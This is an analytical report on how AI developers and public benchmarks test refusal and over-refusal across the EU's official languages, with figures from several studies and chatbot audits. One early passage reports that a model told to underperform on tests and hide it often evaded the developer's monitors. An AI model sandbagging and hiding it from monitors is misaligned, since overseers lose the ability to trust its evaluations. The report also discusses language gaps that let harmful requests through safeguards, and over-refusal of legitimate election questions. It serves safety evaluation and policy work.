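The argument for secrecy is weaker for a list of languages than for the workings of a filter. An attacker can't easily discover how a filter works, but can find out in about a minute whether the model refuses a request in Maltese, by translating it and sending it. An honest user, a school or a regulator needs to know how often the model fails, which takes hundreds of requests and someone to grade the answers. Keeping the list secret therefore hinders them far more than it hinders attackers.

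OpenAI also publishes weaknesses that seem more sensitive than a list of languages. When it instructed Astra to do badly on tests on purpose and hide it, the company's monitors often failed to detect this. If a model tried this covertly, OpenAI writes, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI was right to disclose this, and it is hard to see why disclosing that a model was not tested in Latvian would be more dangerous.

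Scores for each language are a harder case, because a published score of 60% in Maltese would save an attacker some searching. A developer could fix the problem before publishing the score, as software companies do with security flaws. In the meantime, it could name the languages and give a minimum score, such as "at least 95% in every language listed". That would tell a Maltese speaker most of what she needs to know without identifying the weakest language. The developer could also share the full results with regulators or outside evaluators in confidence.

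Naming the languages would not make the cards noticeably longer, either. Anthropic manages it in one sentence.

### The developers on the five grades

For each document, the table shows the best grade that any official EU language gets, with separate grades for harmful requests and over-refusal. The first grade means that the document gives a separate safety result for the language, and the fifth means that the language does not appear in the document.

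| Developer and document | Harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 paper (2024) | First, for six languages | First, for six languages |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card (2026) | Second, for English and French | Second, for English and French |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro card (2026) | Third | Fifth |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 2 announcement (2024) | Fourth | Fourth |
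| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card (2026) | Fifth | Fifth |

The documents differ in age and purpose, so this comparison covers what they report, not how carefully the companies test. OpenAI comes last, although its card describes far more safety tests than Mistral's announcement does. OpenAI almost certainly tests in English, and English gets the fifth grade only because the card's text doesn't mention it.

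None of the five developers names Maltese, Irish, Estonian, Latvian, Slovenian or Lithuanian in a refusal test in these documents. Some of the six may be among the languages Google doesn't name, or may appear in the real user conversations OpenAI draws on. If so, the two companies could move up the table by reporting which languages their tests already cover.

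## Which official EU languages the public safety benchmarks include

Universities, companies and public institutes publish safety benchmarks, which are sets of prompts with a method for scoring a model's answers. If a developer doesn't report safety results for Slovenian, anyone with access to the model can run a benchmark themselves, provided that it exists in Slovenian.

### Nine benchmarks and what they test

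Most of these benchmarks give a model harmful requests and check whether it helps. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi et al., 2024) introduced M-ALERT, which has 15,000 English prompts translated into French, German, Italian and Spanish. XSafety has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), its translations were done by machine and then professionally proofread twice. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu et al., 2025) combines translated prompts with text originally written in the target language. It also includes harmless prompts that look risky, to measure over-refusal. The industry consortium MLCommons launched AILuminate in English in December 2024 and added French in early 2025.

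Two benchmarks with a European focus appeared in 2026. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduced RefusEU, which contains harmful requests in 12 official EU languages. *Schützen* (2026) covers Bulgarian and German.

Other benchmarks deal with toxic text, such as insults and threats. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) consists of 425,000 snippets from the web. A model continues each snippet, and an automatic tool scores the toxicity of the continuation. Microsoft's *RTP-LX* (2023) has over 1,000 toxic prompts and passages per language, mainly for checking whether models and filters recognise them. *PolyGuard* (2025) includes a test set for filters, which must decide whether a prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

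| Benchmark | Languages (official in the EU) | Prompts | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-ALERT | 5 (5) | 15,000 per language, machine-translated from English | Harmful requests |
| XSafety | 10 (4) | 2,800 per language, translated and proofread | Harmful requests |
| LinguaSafe | 12 (3) | 45,000 in total, some translated and some native | Harmful requests and over-refusal |
| AILuminate | 2 (2) in early 2025 | About 24,000 in English, written for the test | Harmful requests |
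| RefusEU | 12 (12) | 1,400 per language, generated by a language model | Harmful requests |
| Schützen | 2 (2) | Adapted to the region | Harmful requests |
| PolyGuard's test set | 17 (10) | 29,000 in total, from real conversations and checked translations | Safety filters |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts | 17 (10) | 425,000 in total, native web text | Toxic text |
| RTP-LX | 38 (22) | Over 1,000 per language, translated by people, plus native prompts in some languages | Toxic text |

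### The 24 languages

In the next table, PTP stands for PolygloToxicityPrompts. "Part" marks the languages for which RTP-LX has translated prompts but none written for the local culture. RTP-LX includes Croatian only under a joint label, BCMS, for Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian.

| Language | M-ALERT | XSafety | LinguaSafe | AILuminate | RefusEU | Schützen | PolyGuard | PTP | RTP-LX |
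|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| French | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| German | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Spanish | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Italian | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Czech | | | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Polish | | | | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Portuguese | | | | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Dutch | | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
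| Swedish | | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Hungarian | | | ✓ | | | | | | ✓ |
| Bulgarian | | | | | | ✓ | | | Part |
| Slovak | | | | | ✓ | | | | Part |
| Slovenian | | | | | ✓ | | | | Part |
| Latvian | | | | | ✓ | | | | Part |
| Lithuanian | | | | | ✓ | | | | Part |
| Danish | | | | | | | | | ✓ |
| Finnish | | | | | | | | | ✓ |
| Greek | | | | | | | | | ✓ |
| Croatian | | | | | | | | | BCMS |
| Romanian | | | | | | | | | Part |
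| Estonian | | | | | | | | | Part |
| Irish | | | | | | | | | |
| Maltese | | | | | | | | | |

Irish and Maltese appear in none of the nine benchmarks. Estonian appears only in RTP-LX, which tests toxic language, so a school couldn't use any benchmark in the table to check how a chatbot handles requests in Estonian for phishing messages or poisons.

Slovenian, Latvian and Lithuanian have better coverage, but only because of RefusEU. Before it came out in June 2026, none of the harmful-request benchmarks in the table covered any of the six smaller official languages.

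Languages with more speakers are not always better covered. The table lists a harmful-request benchmark for Latvian but none for Dutch or Romanian, which have many times more native speakers. Coverage seems to depend a good deal on whether a nearby institution decided to make a test. RefusEU, for example, comes partly from NASK, a Polish state research institute, whose researchers included several central and eastern European languages.

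Over-refusal is covered even less. LinguaSafe tests it, but English, Czech and Hungarian are its only official EU languages. RefusEU's test prompts are all harmful, and RTP-LX checks whether a model can tell toxic text from harmless text, not whether it answers questions. None of the nine benchmarks would show whether a chatbot wrongly refuses a harmless question in Lithuanian, such as which medicines to lock away from children.

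### Why the same languages keep appearing

Benchmark makers often choose languages that their tools support. Friedrich and colleagues chose their five languages because good translation systems and automatic judges existed for them. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* covers 17 languages because Perspective API, which it uses to score toxicity, supports only those 17.

Friedrich and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as the judge, a Meta model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. *PL-Guard* (2025), a paper on a Polish safety benchmark, lists eight languages that Llama Guard supports, the same eight in which Meta tested Llama 3. A researcher who builds on that judge will naturally begin with the languages it supports.

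It is reasonable for any single benchmark to leave out Estonian if its judge can't read it, since a score from that judge would be worse than no score. But when many benchmarks do this, the same few languages get tested again and again. It also becomes harder to build a judge for Estonian, because there is little Estonian test data to check it against.

The gaps matter more because, as LinguaSafe suggests, results in one language don't reliably predict results in another. Ning and colleagues gave each model a vulnerability score for each language, where a lower score is safer.

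| Vulnerability score | English | Czech | Hungarian | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.95 | 14.46 | 28.27 | 7.87 |
| GPT-4o | 15.60 | 16.22 | 30.47 | 19.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.67 | 32.13 | 30.17 | 33.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.70 | 36.57 | 34.28 | 36.22 |

Claude and GPT-4o did about as well in Czech as in English, but roughly twice as badly in Hungarian. Ning and colleagues put Hungarian and Serbian in the same class for amount of online text, yet Claude's score was more than three times higher in Hungarian than in Serbian.

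At least part of the difference probably comes from the models. Some of the material differs between languages, so the Hungarian prompts may have been harder, but then Gemini and Llama should also have done worse in Hungarian than in Czech, and both did slightly better. The Czech results alone would have been a very poor guide to the Hungarian ones, though these models date from 2024 and newer ones may be more even across languages.

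Results can vary just as much by subject within a language. On M-ALERT, 95.5% of Llama 3 8B's answers in Italian were safe, about two points below its English score. On tax crime, however, only 67.7% of its Italian answers were safe, compared with 98.8% in French. M-ALERT can show this kind of weakness because it has 15,000 prompts per language. A benchmark with 100 would probably miss it, since it might contain only two or three on tax.

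M-ALERT also gives some reason for optimism, because English wasn't always the safest language. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small both did worst in English, with Llama giving safe answers to 97.2% of the English prompts and 99.4% of the French ones. However, translation may make models look safer in the other languages than they are. Ning and colleagues cite earlier evidence that translated prompts elicit much less toxicity than text originally written in the language. A French prompt translated from English may be slightly stilted and therefore easier for a model to handle. This would affect a machine-translated Maltese benchmark even more, because translation systems have had less Maltese text to learn from.

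### What exists for the smaller languages

RTP-LX added 11 languages in August 2024, including Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Slovenian. For budgetary reasons, the 11 new languages lack the prompts that native speakers write for their own culture, which are often hard to translate into English.

The same update added Welsh but not Irish or Maltese. Adding a language need not be expensive. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that RTP-LX's translators earned between $19 and $54 an hour. If a translator managed 20 prompts an hour, translating 1,000 prompts into Irish would cost between $950 and $2,700. Having native speakers label each prompt would cost more, but the total would still be tiny compared with what a frontier developer spends on a model.

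In 2024, *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* by Kanepajs and colleagues tested five models in all 24 official EU languages, including Irish and Maltese. The dataset has 2,400 prompts, which would be 100 per language if they were divided equally. The researchers haven't released it, so others can't run the same test on newer models.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026), a paper on safety training in many languages, gives separate figures for all six smaller official languages and for seven models, which shows that working with all six is practical.

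National institutes have also produced related material. For example, the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana published FRENK, a collection of Facebook comments in Slovenian and English about migrants and LGBT people, labelled for abuse. The Slovenian comments contain insults that Slovenians actually use, so a developer could test a filter on them. But the comments aren't requests, so they don't show what a chatbot would refuse.

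Tests of ability omit fewer official EU languages than safety tests do. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) measures how well models perform in 30 languages, including all 24 official ones. It uses automatic translation throughout, and native speakers checked six languages: German, Russian, Chinese, Turkish, Greek and Hungarian. Their corrections were minor and were applied to all 30 languages.

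Developers of a safety benchmark could use this method to make a first version in Maltese, but a Greek speaker who corrects badly designed prompts won't catch wrong Maltese words. Grading would also be harder. *Language Equality has a Price* can score a model's answers with fixed rules, while a refusal test usually needs a grader that reads Maltese well. The best current models may now be good enough at this, but someone would have to compare their judgements with those of Maltese speakers.

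### Three reviews of the field

Reviews of safety research help show whether the nine benchmarks are typical. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) recorded the languages studied in nearly 300 papers that had "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and appeared at the main language technology conferences between 2020 and 2024. They found that the gap between English and other languages was growing, and that even other languages with plenty of text got little attention.

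They also found that papers on English often fail to state which language they studied. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra follows the same habit.

In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed only work that covers languages other than English. They searched Google Scholar and other sources, read 68 studies in full and kept 43. The datasets in those studies cover 111 languages, but a few languages dominate. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18.

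The review also sorts the datasets by Joshi and colleagues' taxonomy of data availability. Almost 90% of the datasets include at least one language from the top class. Only 28.2% include any language from the class called "the Hopefuls", for which Joshi and colleagues gave Maltese and Irish as examples. The share with Maltese or Irish must be smaller, since the class also includes languages such as Zulu and Lao. Fewer than 11% of the datasets include any language from the Uralic family, which contains Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, so the share with Estonian is also below 11%.

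A few datasets cover a very wide range of languages. The broadest in the review covers 107 and may well include both Irish and Maltese. It consists of trolley problems, in which a model has to choose whom a runaway vehicle should hit, so its results give little evidence of whether the model would help someone build a bomb.

Mustafa and Wu examined 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, 27 on safety and 10 on ability. They scored each from 0 to 2 on up to nine features, such as whether native speakers wrote the prompts and whether the results are broken down by language.

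| Mustafa and Wu's findings | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Include at least one low-resource language | 24 of 37 |
| Focus on low-resource languages, among safety benchmarks | 7 of 27 |
| Focus on low-resource languages, among ability benchmarks | 9 of 10 |
| Consist entirely of native prompts | 8 of 37 |
| Measure over-refusal or false alarms systematically | 5 of 27 |
| Ignore dialect and mixed-language text | 18 of 27 |

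The large difference between safety and ability benchmarks partly reflects how Mustafa and Wu chose them. They included the ability benchmarks as examples of good method, and several come from projects set up for African or Indian languages, so 9 out of 10 is not a fair estimate for ability benchmarks in general. The 7 out of 27 for safety benchmarks is more informative, because Mustafa and Wu deliberately included these whether or not they covered low-resource languages.

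Some of the scoring is also subjective. When the second author independently rescored 12 of the benchmarks, only 51% of the scores matched the originals exactly, and agreement was especially weak on whether a benchmark's data was native. The two authors settled the disagreements by rechecking the papers and tightened their definitions, but the count of native benchmarks is best treated as approximate.

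Their review concentrates on Asia, Africa and Latin America, so "low-resource" usually means a language like Bengali or Swahili. A reader can't use the figure of 24 out of 37 to estimate how many benchmarks include Latvian. Their distinction between kinds of scarcity applies better to EU languages. They use "evaluation scarcity" to describe a language that has a fair amount of text but no tests. Maltese, with its large stock of translated EU law, is a good example.

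The review found that makers of safety benchmarks do fairly well at breaking down results by language. Their average score for this was 1.44 out of 2, the highest for any feature. Academic teams with small budgets routinely publish the separate scores for each language that Anthropic and Google leave out of their cards.

### Filters that claim to support many languages

Companies put filters, often called guard models, around their chatbots. A company building a chatbot in Latvian might look for a guard model that lists Latvian as supported, but that listing may only mean that the underlying language model was trained on some Latvian text.

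According to Mustafa and Wu, DuoGuard's makers claim it supports 29 languages but tested it in only four, all of which have plenty of text available. The data they started from was 81.4% English, and the rest was French, Spanish and German. DuoGuard may work well in some of the other 25 languages, but its makers haven't shown that it does.

A filter's score can be much lower in one language than in another. RabakBench, a benchmark from Singapore, tested filters on the languages people use there. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful messages a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect filter scores 100%.

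| Filter | Singlish | Weaker language |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.89% | 2.32% (Tamil) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.50% | 0.06% (Chinese) |

WildGuard was built and tested in English, so its failure in Tamil doesn't contradict any claim made for it. But a company that checked only the score for Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English, would have left its Tamil users with almost no protection. The Chinese result is more surprising, because plenty of Chinese text is available.

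Filters can also block harmless text. Some flag text to which a model assigns a low probability, because many attacks contain strange strings of characters. Ordinary writing in a less common language can also get a low probability. In one test that Mustafa and Wu describe, filters of this kind blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali questions and 97.9% of harmless questions that mixed languages. The rates for Maltese may differ, but Maltese speakers often mix in English, so the second figure is a good reason to test these filters on Maltese.

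PolyGuard presents better evidence for its claim, since it includes a published test set in all 17 languages the filter supports. Ten of these are official EU languages, but none is among the six smaller ones. Mustafa and Wu note that 77% of the filter's training data is machine-translated from English.

These limits also affect the benchmarks, because researchers use guard models as judges. RefusEU graded answers with Llama Guard and PolyGuard, and used GPT-4o-mini to decide when the two disagreed. Slovenian, Latvian and Lithuanian are not on either guard model's list of supported languages. Both models may still handle these languages reasonably well, but if they made the same mistake, the answer would not go to GPT-4o-mini. The RefusEU scores for these three languages are therefore less certain than those for German or French.

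### How Europe's own models test safety

Public money has funded several open models meant to serve European languages better than American and Chinese models do. One might expect their developers to test the models' safety in those languages.

EuroLLM supports 35 languages, including all 24 official EU languages. The multilingual benchmarks that *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) lists cover general knowledge, science and mathematics, and translation. These benchmarks are useful for a model meant mainly to work well in every EU language, but they put Maltese and Estonian only in the fourth of the five grades.

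The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained its Salamandra models on 35 European languages and tested their safety in English, Spanish and Catalan. These are sensible choices for a team in Barcelona, which has plenty of people who can read the answers. As a result, this publicly funded project tested safety in Catalan, which isn't an official EU language, but not in most of the official ones.

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, designed TildeOpen to work particularly well in the Baltic and eastern European languages. It released TildeOpen in 2025 as a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. A refusal test would show little at that stage, so the responsibility for testing falls on whoever turns the model into a chatbot. They could use RefusEU for Latvian and Lithuanian but would need to make their own test for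 Estonian.

Slovenia's GaMS models are a more promising case. Researchers at the University of Ljubljana made them by training Google's open Gemma models further on Slovenian text, and have published results for language understanding and translation. Gemma models already refuse many harmful requests, but further training can make them refuse fewer, even when the new text is harmless. The researchers could easily test for this with the 1,400 Slovenian prompts in RefusEU, and unlike most benchmark makers, they would have no trouble finding Slovenian speakers to check the answers.

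## Tests that put the same request in several languages

A refusal rate in one language is hard to interpret on its own. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in Slovenian, it may answer the other 10% because they are in Slovenian, or it may answer just as many in English. Researchers can check by translating one set of requests into several languages and sending every version to the same model. Any difference in refusals then comes from the language, the translation, the grading or chance.

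Because of chance, a test of 100 harmful requests gives only a rough estimate of how often a model answers them. If it answers eight in Estonian, its true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Measuring the rate precisely in each of the 24 official EU languages would take many more requests, but 100 per language can be enough to detect a trend across all of them.

### All 24 official languages in 2024

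Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange looked for such a trend in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*. They sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in every official EU language to five leading models of 2024. Both sets came from OR-Bench, a collection for measuring over-refusal, and the harmless requests were hard cases that models might wrongly refuse. They translated the requests with Google Translate and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to sort the responses into answered, refused and unclear. "Unclear" included replies that were off topic or said that the model didn't understand the language.

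The test produced 24,000 responses for an estimated $134.54, or about half a cent each, so cost is not a good reason for a frontier developer to skip this kind of test.

The researchers measured how much text each language has by its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. English makes up 43.8% of the archive. Slovenian, Lithuanian and Estonian each have between 0.13% and 0.16%, Latvian has 0.09%, Irish 0.007% and Maltese 0.004%. English has about 10,000 times as much text there as Maltese.

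For each model, the researchers fitted a trend line relating its results to these shares. The table gives the value on each line for a language that makes up 1% of the archive, which is almost exactly Czech's share.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Significantly more in languages with less text? | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0% | No | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.3% | No | 89% |
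| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.5% | No | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | Yes | 37% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.7% | Yes | 39% |

The line for GPT-4o is:

harmful requests answered (%) = 6.44 − 1.05 × log(share of Common Crawl in %)

If the logarithm is natural, this gives about 2.5% for English, 9% for Latvian and 12% for Maltese. The line for Mistral Large 2 is steeper, rising from under 2% in English to about 16% in Maltese. These figures are estimates from the fitted lines; the paper charts the measured result for each language but doesn't print the numbers. Irish and Maltese have far less text than the other languages, so their results strongly influence the slope.

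None of the five models showed a significant trend in over-refusal, so a Maltese speaker was probably not much more likely than an English speaker to have a harmless request refused. Gemini over-refused in both languages, rejecting almost nine in ten of these hard cases.

### How much of the trend is mistranslation?

A Latvian speaker checked 19 harmful requests, from a set of 256, that GPT-4o had answered in Latvian. Two of them had become harmless in translation. The English version of one was a request for ways to take advantage of marginalised groups in business. The Latvian version was a request for ways to use those groups' advantages, and GPT-4o recommended hiring a more diverse workforce. This answer was graded as harmful.

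Errors like this could produce the whole trend if they are more common in languages with less text. A model would look unsafe if it rightly answered requests that had become harmless when translated into Maltese.

All five models received the same translations, but mistranslation could still have produced a trend in only some of them. Claude and Gemini refused most of the harmless requests, so they would probably have refused many of the mistranslated ones too. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, the two models with a trend, refused harmless requests least often, which fits the mistranslation explanation well. Llama fits it less well, because it answered nearly half of the harmless requests and still showed no trend. The trend is probably real for GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, but errors by Google Translate may have exaggerated it.

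All five models are now more than two years old, so their scores are out of date. The method is still useful, and a developer could repeat the test on a current model with better translations.

### What Kanepajs and colleagues asked the EU to do

The paper's main policy recommendation was that the EU should require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report how well each model works in all 24 official languages, and how easily people can get harmful help from it in any natural language.

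The second requirement is broader because anyone with a translation tool can send a model a harmful request in Maltese, whereas only people who use Maltese need the model to work well in it. There are about 7,000 languages, and Kanepajs and colleagues acknowledge that mixtures of languages could make complete testing infeasible, so a regulator would have to choose a sample. The official EU languages would be an obvious choice, but a sample meant to prevent misuse should also include languages like Zulu.

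They did not propose a minimum score because there was no agreed benchmark to base it on. They expected publication alone to help customers compare models and to push developers to improve, with stricter rules possible later. Starting with publication seems right, because a developer could miss a minimum score based on machine-translated requests due to Google Translate's mistakes.

The EU's AI Office would enforce the reporting, and outside auditors would get more access than ordinary users. Public money would fund text collections for languages that have little text available, and time on European supercomputers for safety research. The paper also suggested citizens' juries to find out what people want from AI in their own languages.

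Kanepajs and colleagues suggest that a model with weaker safeguards in some languages could lead to a violation of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds of language. The Charter applies mainly to EU institutions and member states, so this is a better argument for regulators to demand tests than for a user to sue a developer.

### Slovenian, Czech and Valencian in 2025

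Later tests have mostly covered fewer EU languages or focused on open models. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested open Llama models in the 12 languages of RefusEU. *Schützen* collected 47,736 responses per language from models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, but only in Bulgarian and German. *How I Aligned Your Model* includes the six smaller official languages, but it is about retraining models such as Apertus, Olmo and Llama.

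*Beyond Words* (Derner and Batistič, 2025) is one test that includes a smaller official language and a commercial model. It drew three samples of 140 prompts each from a set of 1,402 harmful prompts in seven categories, such as violence and substance abuse. A translation model translated the prompts into Czech, German, Spanish, French and Slovenian, and a separate tool translated the Spanish versions into Valencian, the form of Catalan spoken around Valencia. GPT-4o graded the responses. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of plain-text prompts that the model refused, and the second is the share that drew a harmful answer.

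| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87% / 1% | 74% / 11% | 87% / 2% |
| Spanish | 84% / 1% | 85% / 2% | 90% / 1% |
| French | 80% / 1% | 82% / 4% | 87% / 1% |
| German | 79% / 2% | 79% / 5% | 84% / 4% |
| Czech | 81% / 1% | 80% / 4% | 86% / 2% |
| Valencian | 83% / 1% | 85% / 3% | 82% / 5% |
| Slovenian | 79% / 2% | 73% / 5% | 75% / 9% |

Every model refused least often in Slovenian, although GPT-4.1 mini's refusal rate was equally low in German. The pattern for harmful answers was less consistent. Qwen gave them more than four times as often in Slovenian as in English, a gap too large to be chance. GPT-4.1 mini gave almost none in any language. Llama gave them about twice as often in English as in Slovenian, even though it refused about equally often in both.

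The two figures in a cell don't add up to 100% because many replies are neither refusals nor harmful. GPT-4.1 mini refused 79% of the Slovenian prompts and gave a harmful answer to 2%. The other 19% got harmless replies of other kinds, such as general advice. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) warns against treating a lower refusal rate as evidence that safeguards have failed. For example, refusal rates alone would make GPT-4.1 mini look noticeably less safe in Slovenian than in English.

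Derner and Batistič speak all seven languages between them. They checked some of the translations and found them acceptable, but did not measure how translation errors affected the scores. Batistič works in Ljubljana, which may help explain why Slovenian was included.

### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in ten EU languages

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 languages, of which ten are official in the EU: Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish and Swedish. It includes none of the six smaller ones. The study gives GPT-5.2 a multilingual safety score of 77.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 67%. These scores are averages of F1, the measure that RabakBench uses for filters. They show how well the models judged whether other text was safe, not how often they handled requests safely.

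A model that recognises a threat in Polish has at least some of the understanding it needs to refuse a harmful request in Polish. But it may still help with a request that it would have labelled harmful, so these scores don't measure how often it refuses.

The study used two test sets, PolyGuard's and ML-Bench. PolyGuard's relies largely on translations of the same material. ML-Bench covers seven official EU languages, and its content differs by language because it draws on the AI rules and guidelines of countries where each language is spoken. The table shows F1 scores for judging answers.

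| Model | PolyGuard, English | PolyGuard, French | ML-Bench, English | ML-Bench, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

On ML-Bench, all five models do worst in French out of the seven EU languages. This is probably because the French part of the test is harder. It is less likely that five companies all neglected French, which has far more text available than Dutch. Results in French are also close to those in English on PolyGuard's material. Tests based on local rules are useful, but they can't show how much of a gap between languages comes from the language itself, because the questions differ too.

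Another part of the study examined the models' own answers under attack. In one test, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe answers 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. Chinese text is plentiful, so a shortage of text can't be the only reason safeguards fail outside English.

### Chatbots that refused election questions

Most of these researchers tested models through an API, without the filters and instructions that a company adds to its own chatbot. Audits of public chatbots test the models with those additions.

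The most detailed test of this kind for EU languages comes from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. By July 2024, Microsoft and Google had made their chatbots decline questions about elections, after earlier investigations found factual errors and advice on spreading disinformation in their answers. That month, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, in *Chatbots*, checked how consistently the chatbots declined such questions. They wrote 100 questions that an ordinary voter might ask, 50 about the European elections and 50 about the American one. Native speakers checked the translations, and the researchers then put each question to Microsoft's Copilot twice in each of ten languages.

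| Language | EU election questions refused | US election questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| German | 28% | 20% |
| Romanian | 20–30% | 64% |

Copilot refused less than a third as often in German as in English. A lack of German text can hardly be the cause, since German has more native speakers in the EU than any other language. Copilot's refusals came from a separate filter that replaced the answer with a stock phrase, and Microsoft had presumably set it up unevenly across languages. The filter's refusals also varied by election. When the researchers compared 20 matching questions in Dutch, Copilot refused 45% of those about the American election but only 25% of those about the European one.

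Google's Gemini was much more consistent, refusing 98 of 100 questions in English, German, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. ChatGPT had no such filter and answered most of them, sometimes wrongly. One wrong answer was that voting in European elections was not compulsory in any member state, although it is in five.

Romano and colleagues treat refusal as the safe behaviour and see the low refusal rate in German as a failure of protection. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, on German elections, likewise urges companies to make their chatbots avoid elections and politics in every language. But whether voting is compulsory is a legitimate question, so refusing to answer it is over-refusal in the sense used here. By that standard, English speakers got the worst service and German speakers some of the best.

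Both views have some merit. A voter who wrongly believes that voting is optional could break the law, so a refusal is better than a false answer. A correct answer with a link to the electoral authority would be better still. As models become more accurate, the case for blanket refusal gets weaker. An auditor who reports refusals should therefore also check the accuracy of the answers that models do give.

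The results were out of date three months later, when Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) repeated the EU questions in four of the languages for *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*. Copilot's refusal rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and was roughly 30% in all four languages. The gap between languages had almost disappeared, but only because the filter now blocked far fewer questions in English and Polish.

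The API versions of Gemini and ChatGPT did not have the election filter. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, found the same difference during German state elections. Gemini blocked election questions very effectively in the browser but answered them through the API, where 45% to 60% of its answers were inaccurate. A school using a custom app built on a model can't assume that the app behaves like the company's own chatbot, in Estonian or any other language.

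The AI Forensics audit included none of the six smaller official languages. It covered English, German, French, Italian, Polish, Spanish, Dutch, Romanian, Swedish and Greek. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) is slightly more relevant because it reports Gemini's responses by country. Of 24 prompts for each country, Gemini answered three for Latvia, three for Malta, six for Ireland and nine for Slovenia. But the figure for Malta covers questions about Maltese politics, not questions in Maltese. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) examined language gaps in answers to election questions, but the elections were in the United States.

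### When a difference between languages misleads

The Latvian example shows how one bad translation can make a model look unsafe. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to measure how much such problems matter. They sent 315 harmful requests in ten languages to models from five developers, and repeated each request ten times. English and Italian were the only official EU languages. They then estimated the chance of a safe response with a formula from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the question:

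P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket describes the model, with θ for its general safety and δ for how much its safety differs in this language. The second describes the difficulty of the test, with β for the request in English, γ for the language in general, and τ for anything unusual about this request in this language. α is larger for requests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply.

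The mistranslated Latvian question would have a high τ, because many models would answer it in Latvian and refuse it in English. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values. In a machine-translated Maltese test, a native speaker should therefore check at least the requests with surprising results.

As on M-ALERT, English was not always the safest language. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 combinations of model and settings, and 22 of them gave harmful answers most often in English, including all those with a Grok or DeepSeek model. The Grok models gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. A Latvian result for one developer's models would therefore be weak evidence about another developer's models.

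Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it hadn't understood the request. They found incomprehension in 2.2% of its responses, and correcting for it changed the rate of harmful answers by less than one percentage point.

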